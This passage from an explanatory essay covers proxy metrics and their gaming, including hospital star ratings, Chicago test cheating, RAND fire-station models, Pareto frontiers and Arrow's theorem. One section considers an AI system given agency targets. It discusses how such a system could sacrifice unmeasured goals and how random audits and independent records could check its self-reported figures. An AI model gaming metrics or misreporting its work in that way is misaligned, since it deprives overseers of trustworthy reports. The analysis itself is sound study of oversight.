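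Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between resemblance to the winners and quality. It fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, with the smallest drop in books (0.018) and the largest in general web pages (0.107). Rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop. When pages moved towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell by 0.036 rather than 0.104 in news, and didn't fall at all in retail and debate.

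However, quality did not steadily decline, and in retail it rose. The pages also hardly became more alike, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization. The ranking therefore became a worse guide to quality without making the pages worse, which is close to what Goodhart first described. The drops are small, and the rewriting model was instructed to preserve facts, which real writers might not do. Web pages also serve a practical purpose, so the result applies only loosely to novels.

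### One score, many works

All of these measures score one work at a time, so maximizing them can produce a collection with too little variety. Suppose 60 of 100 readers rate comedies 10 and tragedies 2, and the other 40 do the reverse. Comedies average 6.8 and tragedies 5.2, so a generator trained to maximize the average will write only comedies. If it wrote both and let people choose, every reader could have works they rate 10. More accurate ratings would not help, because the averages are already exact.

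The usual penalty for moving away from the original model preserves a little variety. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each work by exp(score/β). A generator that began with equal numbers of comedies and tragedies would end up with 83 percent comedies if β is 1, and 96 percent if β is 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues found signs that language models already lack variety. They gave each of more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. The researchers scored how similar the answers were by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1. Answers from the same model to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and answers from different models averaged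 between 0.71 and 0.82.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity arises because the responses answer the same question. Comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief are different ideas, but both answers are short metaphors about time. Pairs with different ideas like these typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. A direct count also shows convergence. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river.

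People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit. Neither paper compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues also leave open why the range of answers is narrow. Training on preferences could narrow it, as in the comedy example, but the models may also have learned from overlapping data.

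### Searching without a target

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think the trouble starts with having a fixed target at all. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they tested a method called novelty search, which rewards a candidate for being unlike those that came before it. Its score is the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours among current and earlier candidates:

novelty(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

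In their best-known experiment, simulated robots had to get through a maze full of dead ends. A search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. The robots kept getting stuck behind walls near the exit, because getting around them required first moving away from it, which lowered their score. Novelty search, which rewarded robots only for finishing somewhere new, succeeded in 39 of 40 runs.

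Picbreeder, a website built by Stanley's research group, applied a similar idea to pictures. Visitors picked the abstract images they liked, and the site bred variations from them. Visitors could also start from pictures that others had published. Over many generations, they arrived at recognizable skulls, butterflies and cars. Stanley bred a car from a picture that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes turned into wheels. Someone selecting pictures for their resemblance to a car would not have chosen the face.

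Brian Woolley and Stanley (2011) then ran an automated search that encoded images in the same way and was rewarded for matching one of these pictures. It mostly failed, even with far more generations than the visitors had needed. Most of the intermediate pictures that lead to a skull don't look like one, so a search scored on resemblance gets little reward for finding them.

The experiment shows that a precise description of a good result can be a poor guide to reaching it. This is a different problem from a bad proxy, because the target was exactly the picture the researchers wanted. But they chose targets that visitors had already found. A visitor who set out to breed a particular skull might also have failed, so the experiment doesn't show that browsing is a reliable way to get a specific picture.

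Novelty search also depends on a measure, because someone must decide what counts as different. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, which made sense because the goal was to reach the exit. If a computer compares pictures pixel by pixel, any two screens of random dots are very different, though people would find them all the same. Measures based on meaning have similar weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues considerably raised the measured variety of metaphors by telling models to avoid clichés, or to act as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea became less common, but the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably rise, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled. An optimizer maximizing this measured variety could therefore score well by writing nonsense.

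Picbreeder avoided the nonsense because people chose among the pictures. They had no final target, but used their taste to judge the new pictures at every step. A generator could similarly use novelty to propose works and let people choose among them. It would produce fewer works than one trained on a score, since somebody has to look at them, and experts and everyone else would again disagree about which works to choose.

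## What have numerical targets done in public agencies?

Governments set numerical targets for their staff long before anyone trained a model on a score, so the evidence about targets is older and richer than the evidence about AI that makes art. Unlike an optimizer, staff have their own reasons for doing the work and limited hours to do it in. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of how rewards affect people in this position.

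### Rewarding one task out of two

Their main example is a teacher whose pay might depend on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, but the school also wants the teacher to encourage creative thinking, which nobody can measure. In the model, people enjoy work up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed salary will do a fair amount of both. A bonus for test scores increases the teacher's effort on basic skills. It may also reduce effort on everything else, since each extra hour of work makes the next one more tiring.

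The school has to decide how large the bonus should be. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the model gives

best bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the school of an extra hour on basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on creative thinking, and *d* is the number of hours of creative thinking that each extra hour on basic skills displaces.

Suppose *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 12. If an extra hour on basic skills displaces no other teaching, the best bonus is the full 10. If it displaces half an hour, the best bonus is 4. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives −2, meaning the school would gain by paying for lower scores. But teachers could then earn money by letting pupils do badly, so in practice the school should pay no bonus. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

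Even if a test measures basic skills perfectly, it can be best to pay no bonus for scores, because the harm comes from the other work the teacher drops to raise them. If the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, any bonus worth paying is smaller.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result about a builder who remodels a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care or courtesy. They assume that the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and that the job is worthless if done with no care. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to spend every hour on speed, while a builder on a flat fee will divide the hours as the owner asks. Real builders and teachers usually have some pride in their work, so the result is an extreme case, but it helps explain why so many employers who could pay for performance choose not to.

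The model also suggests alternatives to weak rewards. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and reward only the first worker strongly. An employer can also forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured work, which may be why bureaucrats on fixed salaries have so many rules.

### What managers can see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe the daily work of their staff and whether they can observe its results.

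| | Managers can observe results | Managers cannot easily observe results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe work** | Production agencies, such as a tax office | Procedural agencies, such as a workplace safety inspectorate |
| **Managers cannot easily observe work** | Craft agencies, such as an army at war | Coping agencies, such as a school or a police patrol |

Targets are safest in production agencies, where managers can observe both the work and its results. A safety inspectorate can count its inspections but can't easily tell how many accidents they prevented, so its managers tend to enforce procedures. Generals at war can see whether their army took a hill, even if they saw little of the fighting. In a coping agency, managers can observe neither the work nor its results, and a target will cover only the small part of the job that leaves a record.

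A single agency can fall into several categories. A hospital can time a patient's wait almost as easily as a tax office can count returns, but it has much more difficulty telling whether the patient got good care. A target for waiting times may therefore succeed in shortening waits and still distort the rest of the hospital's work.

When a reported figure improves, staff may have falsified the record, they may have shifted effort away from unmeasured work, or the agency may have become better at what it measures. The last two can easily happen together, and so can all three.

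### Stars for English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing ratings of zero to three stars for public health care organizations in England, a system that became known as "targets and terror". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the ratings combined about 50 targets, with a few key ones counting most. Managers whose hospitals did badly were more likely to lose their jobs, while those whose hospitals did well gained more freedom from central control.

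Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004, 5.3 percent did. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000, but after this became a key target, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost no patients waiting more than a year for planned treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares of patients waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 percent.

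A third of ambulance services had falsely "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses normally declines fairly smoothly as response time increases, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine. Services also had discretion over definitions. They classed anything from under 10 percent to over 50 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening, and they started the clock at different moments.

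The National Audit Office also reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

Other hospitals met their targets by neglecting patients the targets did not cover. One large hospital saw new eye patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate. Some emergency departments left patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and many practices reportedly met it by refusing to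 book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organizations gamed their targets, between 7 and 33 percent in the studies they cite. These studies covered different targets and used different methods, so the range is not an estimate for the whole health service. Nobody had systematically audited the data, and much of the evidence was found by chance. Bevan and Hood therefore say they don't know how much of the reported improvement was real. They also fear that gaming spreads as honest managers find they are worse off for not doing it.

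Patient surveys offer one check on the waiting times hospitals reported, since hospitals did not compile the answers. In 2002–03, most hospital trusts reported seeing 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. The official figures overstated hospitals' performance, but the survey results suggest that it did improve.

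### Did patients wait less?

Scotland provides a better test for planned treatment, because it had the same health care system but did not adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the two countries from 1997–98 to 2003–04 with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

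Subtracting the Scottish change removes anything that affected both countries equally. Suppose the share of patients waiting over six months falls from 30 to 22 percent in England and from 20 to 18 percent in Scotland. England improved by eight points, but two of those points would probably have come without the policy, so its estimated effect is six points.

Propper and colleagues estimated that the English regime cut the number of people waiting over six months by about 20 percent and the number waiting over a year by nearly 60 percent. The figures varied with the data used, but all three sources showed a reduction. Waits fell across the whole range, so hospitals had not shortened the longest waits simply by making everyone else wait longer. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than a rising official score, but it does not rule out falsified lists. Health spending may also have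 grown faster in England than in Scotland, although the researchers tried to account for this.

Scotland also had a waiting-time guarantee, but no manager lost a job for missing it. So Propper and colleagues measured the effect of closely monitored targets with penalties, compared with looser targets that had few consequences. Wales offers a similar comparison. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) note in *Naming & Shaming* that Wales resembled England in policy, organization and resources before 2001, and that afterwards the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed.

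Propper and colleagues say that their data cannot show unintended consequences. According to the Office of Health Economics (2016), a follow-up paper found no decline in the quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions. That is some evidence against widespread harm, but neither measure counts people who, like the eye patients, lose their sight while waiting for a check-up.

The most striking evidence for targets comes from emergency departments. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) reprints the abstract of a study that estimated the effects of a four-hour limit from the way waiting times bunched around it. The researchers found that the limit shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 percent. It also distorted medical decisions, because doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to expensive hospital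 beds. But after comparing patients with different needs and hospitals with different levels of crowding, the researchers thought the shorter waits had probably saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

This complicates the evidence of gaming. Bevan and Hood list a peak in emergency waiting times at four hours as a sign of distorted output, but doctors hurrying to see patients before the deadline would also produce that peak, and in this case the hurry seems to have helped. The ambulance spike does look like false reporting, because staff apparently changed the times afterwards.

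Hospital waiting times may be unusually well suited to targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, suggest that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve, and hardly anyone defended waits of over a year. Waiting is also a harm in itself, so a shorter wait is worth something even if nothing else improves, whereas a higher test score is worth little if the pupil has learned nothing.

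### Chicago classrooms and Chinese provinces

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used test data alone to identify false reporting in Chicago's public schools, which had begun to attach serious consequences to standardized test results in 1996. They searched years of results for classes with both a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year, when the pupils had a different teacher, and a suspicious pattern of answers. In one such pattern, many pupils gave the same answers to a run of difficult questions.

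Either feature alone could be innocent, since a good teacher can produce a jump in scores and pupils who learned the same lesson may make the same mistakes. The two together are much harder to explain unless someone changed or supplied the answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and found that such cheating became more common where the stakes rose.

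In 2002 the school system let researchers check their method for detecting cheating by retesting more than 100 classes under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept them. Retesting could therefore distinguish real learning from fraud, but it could not show whether the good teachers had neglected subjects outside the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a cruder case from South Carolina, where a ninth-grade teacher passed test answers to her geography pupils in 1989 to improve her rating.

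*Juking the Stats?* (2016), Jeremy Wallace's study of economic growth in Chinese provinces, also uses an independent measure. China's central leaders use growth in gross domestic product (GDP) to judge provincial officials, who also influence the statistics. Wallace compared reported GDP growth with growth in electricity use, which normally moves with it but attracts less attention. The gap between them widened in years when a province's leadership changed, which is when a good figure would be most useful to an ambitious official.

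A gap alone would prove little, because an economy that shifts from steel to software needs less power for the same output. But such shifts are unlikely to coincide with changes of leadership. A rush of real construction wouldn't explain the pattern either, since building uses electricity. Wallace's evidence is still indirect, and it doesn't show which figures were false. Electricity use would also lose much of its value as a check if Beijing began promoting officials for it.

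### Fire stations in New York

In the English, Chicago and Chinese cases, people were trying to look good, but in New York's fire department a computer optimized the proxy. According to The Markup, which draws mainly on Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, the city used models from the RAND Corporation, a think tank, in the 1970s to find fire stations it could close without losing much protection. Officials had previously judged stations by measures such as deaths and property damage. The models focused on response time, from the alarm to the arrival of a fire engine.

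Response time was attractive partly because it follows simple geometry. Two of the project's researchers, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, showed in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973) that the average distance an engine travels is roughly proportional to

√(area / number of available engines)

Suppose a district has 16 engines, all free when an alarm comes in. Closing a quarter of the stations leaves 12 engines and raises the average distance to a fire by only 15 percent. If fires usually occupy eight of the 16, however, the same closures cut the number of free engines from eight to four, and the average distance rises by 41 percent. So even judged by response time alone, closing busy stations does far more harm than closing quiet ones.

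According to The Markup, RAND nevertheless used its models to recommend closing 34 of the city's busiest stations, many in the South Bronx, and the models wrongly predicted that the results would not be much worse. The models also left out what happens after an engine arrives, when firefighters have to find the right building, get inside and rescue people. Firefighters also need working hydrants, and crews that are always out at fires have less time to inspect them.

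By 1977, fire and abandonment had devastated more than 2,000 blocks in the area and displaced a quarter of a million people. The Markup calls the algorithm the crucial factor, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The fire department attributed less than 7 percent of the fires to arson, which is a good reason to doubt that landlords or tenants burned the area down. But that figure doesn't show how many buildings would have survived if the stations had stayed open, and the losses include buildings that people simply abandoned.

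City officials also often kept open stations that the model had selected for closure in politically influential neighbourhoods, and instead made further cuts in places that had already lost stations. Firefighters' unions sued, claiming that the closures were racially motivated, but the courts relied on RAND's data and dismissed the case. Numbers can be a useful check on officials' discretion, but here they helped hide the changes officials had made to the plan.

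The harm from optimizing a proxy can also take a long time to appear. The Markup repeats an example from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, in which Prussian officials counted only the timber they could sell. They cleared the undergrowth and planted identical trees in straight rows. The first generation grew very well. In the second, timber production collapsed, because decaying undergrowth had kept the soil healthy and the uniform trees were vulnerable to storms and disease. This took about a century, so an official who checked the harvest every year would have seen good results for an entire career.

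### Four remedies and their costs

Better design can reduce these problems. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses several ways to make a metric harder to exploit, but most of them make it less fair or less open.

If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, then science, art and sport do not affect it. Adding even a rough measure of the time spent on art gives the school a reason not to drop it. Using several measures can also make the assessment fairer to people whose strengths lie outside the main one. But it is expensive, and staff may no longer know what matters most. It also fails if people can game every measure in the same way, so adding a science test does not help if teachers are giving out the answers. Bevan and Hood report that the English star ratings, which had about 50 targets, bore no relation to the quality of intensive care.

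**Secrecy.** People can't aim at a measure they don't know about. Examiners publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret, so pupils do best by studying the whole subject. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients. A statistical check applied to past records would have identified him in 1988, but they think he would have kept his killings below the threshold if he had known about the check. Secrecy also prevents people from preparing for an assessment and makes it harder to challenge. Secrets also leak, and a manager who knows the measure can favour friends.

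**Randomization.** An agency can draw the weights on different measures by lot, or choose at random which records to audit. Suppose a service gains *G* by falsifying a record that nobody checks and loses *L* if an auditor finds it. With a probability *p* of an audit, honesty pays when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

To deter cheating when auditors check one record in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. Random audits save money, but one service may be punished while another, equally dishonest, is missed. Random weights are harder to defend, because honest staff can lose a bonus through bad luck. Bevan and Hood reply that an agency can publish the rules of a lottery without revealing the numbers in advance. People can then hold the agency to those rules, even though they can't predict the result.

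If evaluators choose the measure after the work is finished, nobody can have aimed at it, and evaluators can ignore any figure that someone has clearly manipulated. But this gives evaluators a lot of power, and they may choose whatever supports a decision they have already made. Manheim suggests letting them only drop or reweight items from a published list, or having an outsider choose. The delay also makes it harder for staff to learn from the result.

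Manheim also suggests using measurements without attaching rewards to them. A hospital could use waiting times to find which departments need help. Bevan and Hood would keep targets but add independent audits of the data and face-to-face inspections at random times. An inspector who visits a ward can talk to worried staff, and much of the English evidence of gaming came from inspections. All of this costs money, but it is fairer than using secret measures because the people inspected can explain themselves.

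### If the agent is an AI system

An agency might one day give such targets to an AI system. The system would respond to Manheim's remedies differently from a clerk.

Using several metrics would still help, and complexity would matter less, since a training procedure can handle hundreds of metrics that would confuse a manager. But a strong optimizer may sacrifice whatever the metrics don't cover, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

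Keeping a metric secret doesn't help if developers train the AI system on it, because training shifts the system towards behaviour that scores well, whether or not anyone has described the metric to it. A secret metric works only if developers keep it out of training and use it to check the finished system. But if they test 100 versions and keep the one with the best secret score, they have started to optimize that score too. Secrecy is less unfair to an AI system than to a clerk whose career is at stake, but citizens whose claims the system decides would still have good reason to ask how the agency judges it.

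Random weights would lose most of their effect on an AI system. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agency counts only speed or only accuracy, and a worker has ten units of effort to divide between them. Putting all ten into speed scores either ten or zero, for an average of five, while an even split always scores five. A cautious employee will split the effort, but a system trained to maximize its average score has no reason to prefer either plan. Random audits would still work during training if they catch false reports and the penalty satisfies the inequality above. After training, a penalty has no effect unless developers retrain the system or the agency stops using it.

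Choosing measures afterwards would remain useful for much the same reason as a secret check, and it could catch tricks that nobody had foreseen. But once developers use the new measure as a fixed reward for further training, it becomes another target. The officials who bought the system might also pick a measure that makes it look good, so it would be safer for someone else to choose.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weak rewards transfers less easily to AI. It relies on a teacher who will do some unmeasured work for a flat salary. The nearest equivalent is to optimize a language model only lightly, so that it keeps most of what it learned before reward-based training. But what it keeps may not include everything the agency cares about.

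Independent records would transfer best to AI systems. A system that handles benefit claims and logs its own processing times is much like an ambulance service that reports its own response times. The agency could have another office time a random sample of claims and ask the claimants whether the decisions were right. It would have to protect that sample from the system and its own staff, who might otherwise give the easy cases special treatment.

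## Why is it hard to combine conflicting political goals into one objective?

A benefits office can audit its records to learn how long people wait for a decision and how many decisions are wrong, but not to learn how many extra days of waiting are worth accepting to avoid a mistake. Farrell and Shalizi consider this kind of choice a more basic obstacle to optimizing government than bad metrics, and they take two examples from a 1958 book by Herbert Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson.

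The Work Projects Administration, which employed Americans who had lost their jobs in the Great Depression, had to choose between "pump priming" (public spending meant to restart the private economy) and immediate help for the unemployed. Building a dam supports private firms by using their steel, cement and machinery, while clearing a park does less for industry but spends nearly the whole budget on wages. The War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, faced a similar conflict between military and civilian needs. Simon and his colleagues concluded that the chain from an agency's daily work to its ultimate aims is seldom complete. Farrell and Shalizi add that officials also face such choices while carrying out a policy, so a decision at the top does not settle them.

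### Vague, disputed and incommensurable goals

"Help for the unemployed" is a vague goal because it doesn't specify whether someone who works one day a week counts as unemployed. An agency can fix this by adopting a definition, though any definition will leave some people out. People can still disagree when their goals are precise. A general and a farmer may each know exactly how much steel they want for tanks and for tractors, but want different amounts.

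Goals are incommensurable when there is no agreed common unit for comparing them. Even one person with full authority and no opponents can face this problem. The head of the War Production Board could have counted every tank and tractor correctly and still not known how many tractors a tank was worth. Better data might have shown how much food a tractor would help grow, but not how much food to give up for a tank.

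In practice these difficulties overlap, because defining a problem often means taking a side. Someone who thinks of poverty as a lack of income will want higher benefits, while someone who thinks of it as a lack of skills will want more colleges. Each could meet their own target exactly, and the other would still say that poverty was as bad as ever. Such problems are often called wicked problems, a term from the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argued that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. They thought it made no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

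That exception covers much of government, since laws often specify who is eligible for a benefit and what the office must check. Rittel and Webber also went too far in claiming that social policies can't be meaningfully correct or false. A policy that makes people wait longer and causes more errors is a mistake whether someone cares about speed or accuracy.

### Four plans for one office

Suppose the benefits office can choose one of four plans and wants both short waits and few errors. To combine the two goals, it needs a trade-off weight, *w*, which is the number of extra days of waiting it would accept to lower the error rate by one percentage point. It then picks the plan with the lowest score:

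score = days + *w* × error rate

| Plan | Days' wait | Errors (%) | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 5 | Score if *w* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | **18** | 50 | 106 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 24 | **40** | 68 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 33 | 45 | **66** |
| D | 18 | 7 | 25 | 53 | 102 |

A and B tie when 10 + 8*w* = 20 + 4*w*, which gives *w* = 2.5. B and C tie when *w* = 10. So A wins if *w* is below 2.5, B wins between 2.5 and 10, and C wins above 10. A computer can find the best plan for any weight, even among millions of plans, but the table gives no basis for choosing *w*. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wrote in a 2023 blog post that "you can't optimize a trade-off."

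The slogan is right about the weight, but optimization can do more without one than the slogan suggests. If someone proposes a fifth plan with a 25-day wait and 5 percent errors, the office can reject it at once because B is better on both counts. The calculation also shows that officials can choose the same plan without agreeing on an exact weight. An official who would accept three extra days of waiting to cut errors by one percentage point and another who would accept nine disagree strongly about the value of accuracy, but both should choose B.

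D never has the lowest score, because A scores lower whenever *w* is below 8 and B scores lower whenever *w* is above 0.67. Yet no plan has both shorter waits and fewer errors than D. If a minister has promised that waits won't exceed 19 days and errors won't exceed 7.5 percent, D is the only plan that keeps the promise.

The office would pick D if it used a different objective function. It could divide each figure by its limit and minimize the larger fraction, which is 0.95 for D, 1.05 for B, 1.07 for A and 1.58 for C. Adding weighted goals together is therefore itself a choice. It assumes, for instance, that an extra day matters as much to someone who has waited 10 days as to someone who has waited 30. The office could also improve on D by randomly sending half its claims through A and half through B, for an average wait of 15 days and 6 percent errors, but it would then treat two people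 with identical claims differently.

The error rate hides another trade-off because it counts wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equally. An office with 4 percent errors might be refusing three eligible people for every ineligible person it pays, or the reverse. *On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* describes the same choice in designing predictive models. Someone has to weigh the harms and benefits of each kind of right and wrong answer, and the decision-maker's preferences usually go into a single performance metric before training.

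### Leaving the choice open

Analysts can avoid choosing a weight by giving officials every plan except those that another plan beats on one goal and at least matches on the rest. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier, and here it includes all four plans. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, used this approach for decisions that affect both a private objective such as profit and a public one such as social welfare. They estimated the frontier from data so that a decision-maker could see how much of one objective they would have to give up for each gain in the other.

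This works best with very few goals. Suppose 100 plans score at random, and independently, on each goal. With two goals, about five plans will be on the frontier. With ten goals, more than 90 will be, because nearly every plan is good at something. Real goals often move together, which makes the frontier smaller, but the problem still occurs in practice. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the company's program-writing system AlphaEvolve, recommends three to five metrics. With more than that, it warns, almost every program is ahead on at least one metric, and the system spends most of its time on trivial or noisy ones. The guide suggests dropping some metrics or combining them, but combining them requires weights again.

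Someone still has to make a political choice among the few plans on the frontier. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that this choice is the same question of fairness that people wanted to answer. Moving from A to C spares some people an error but makes everyone else wait an extra 20 days.

### When neither option is better

An honest official may be unable to say whether A or B is better. Philosophers have a test that often shows the two are not tied. Suppose someone improves A slightly by cutting its wait from 10 days to 9. If A and B had been exactly tied, the improved A would now be better than B. But an official who found the first choice hard will usually find this one just as hard.

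No single score can describe this official's preferences. If A and B had equal scores, an improved A that scored higher than A would also score higher than B. The official therefore lacks the consistent ranking that an optimizer needs.

The usual fix is to use a range of weights. Suppose the official is sure only that *w* lies between 2 and 3. At 2, the improved A wins with the lower score, 25 to B's 28. At 3, B wins, 32 to 33. The range leaves that choice open, as the official does, but it still ranks the improved A above the original and B above C at every weight. An optimizer can use the range to rule out C, but a person then has to choose from the remaining options without further guidance from the scores.

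### What a Soviet planner would have needed

The benefits office lacks only one weight. Shalizi considered the same problem for a whole economy in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on the dream of replacing the market with an optimal plan. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming independently of George Dantzig and hoped to use it for economic planning. His objective function was a weighted sum of everything the economy produced. The weights determine how many extra diapers, for example, would make up for one fewer bed sheet.

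Kantorovich avoided choosing weights by assuming that the planners already had a "given assortment", meaning a fixed ratio between goods. Suppose a mill has 1,500 hours of machine time, and a diaper takes one hour and a towel two. If the planners want three diapers for every towel, the best plan is 900 diapers and 300 towels. If they want equal numbers, the best plan is 500 of each. Both plans use all the machine time, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. As Shalizi says, this only postpones the difficulty, because somebody must still choose the ratio.

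A firm can use its profits to work out how many more diapers it must sell to make up for selling one towel fewer. The planners of a whole economy can't do the same, because they set the prices that determine the profits. They have to weight each product themselves, using what economists call planners' preferences. The economist Alec Nove put the number of identifiably different Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so each product needs a separate weight for each place. With 1,000 places, that makes 12 billion weights.

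Shalizi estimates that a computer would need about a thousand years to solve a problem of that size, even under generous assumptions about its speed. A better computer could eventually overcome this, but it wouldn't supply the weights, and any one planner would have to make most of them up. Citizens couldn't debate 12 billion numbers either. They could vote on a summary of the plan, such as more housing and less steel, but officials would then fill in the details, which depend on values just as much as the summary does.

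A dictator would end the disagreement but not solve the problem, because one person has no real opinion about most of the economy and would also have to delegate the details. Shalizi admits he can't prove that the problem can't be solved. Unless someone finds a solution, he expects officials to set the weights through internal bargaining, arbitrary choices and favouritism.

His argument is strongest for a whole economy, and he accepts that planning works within limited domains. It applies less strongly to an office with four plans and two goals, which is much more like a firm than the Soviet Union.

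### Voting on the goals

Voting can go wrong even when the list of options is short. Suppose the office has spare money for one improvement, and three committee members rank the possibilities as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Faster decisions | Fewer errors | Help with forms |
| Ben | Fewer errors | Help with forms | Faster decisions |
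| Cal | Help with forms | Faster decisions | Fewer errors |

Suppose a committee has three members. Ana and Cal prefer faster decisions to fewer errors, Ana and Ben prefer fewer errors to help with forms, and Ben and Cal prefer help with forms to faster decisions. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so they give an optimizer nothing to maximize. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever writes the agenda can decide the result.

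The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a weakness of majority voting. He considered every possible method of turning the rankings of two or more voters into a ranking for the group, where there are at least three options, and asked for these conditions:

1. The method gives a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings the voters hold.
2. If every voter prefers X to Y, the group does too.
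3. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

With a finite number of voters, the only methods that satisfy all three conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always prefers whatever one particular voter prefers.

Most practical methods violate the third condition. Suppose five voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank X first, Y second and Z last, and the other two rank Y first, Z second and X last. Y wins with seven points to X's six. If Z drops out, X beats Y by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed how they rank X against Y. An official who can add an option with no chance of winning can therefore change which option wins.

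Arrow's theorem says that no method is safe for every possible set of rankings, but many votes don't end in a circle. Suppose three voters use the office's formula and differ only in their weights, which are 1, 5 and 12. They prefer A, B and C respectively, but B beats each of the others by two votes to one. When voters differ only in a single weight, the plan favoured by the middle voter can't lose to any other. Circles become possible when people disagree about several things at once, as the committee did and as people often do in political disputes.

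### Putting a price on everything

Cost-benefit analysis avoids votes by converting every effect of a policy into money, often by estimating what people would pay for it. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims, and claimants would on average pay $4 to get a decision a day sooner and $1,600 to avoid a wrong one. Deciding every claim a day sooner is then worth $4,000, and lowering the error rate by one percentage point, which prevents ten wrong decisions, is worth $16,000. The weight is 16,000/4,000 = 4, so the office should choose B.

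This has advantages, because the weight is public and different departments can use the same one. If one department saves a life for every $2 million it spends and another saves one for every $20 million, moving $20 million from the second to the first saves nine more lives. Anyone who refuses to put a price on life will miss that opportunity, and may be using two different prices without noticing.

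But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. If the claimants were richer and would pay $10 to save a day, *w* would drop to 1.6 and the office should choose A. Shalizi makes a similar complaint about markets, which let people signal their needs only to the extent that they have money to spend. Analysts can correct for this by giving a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's, but someone has to decide how much more.

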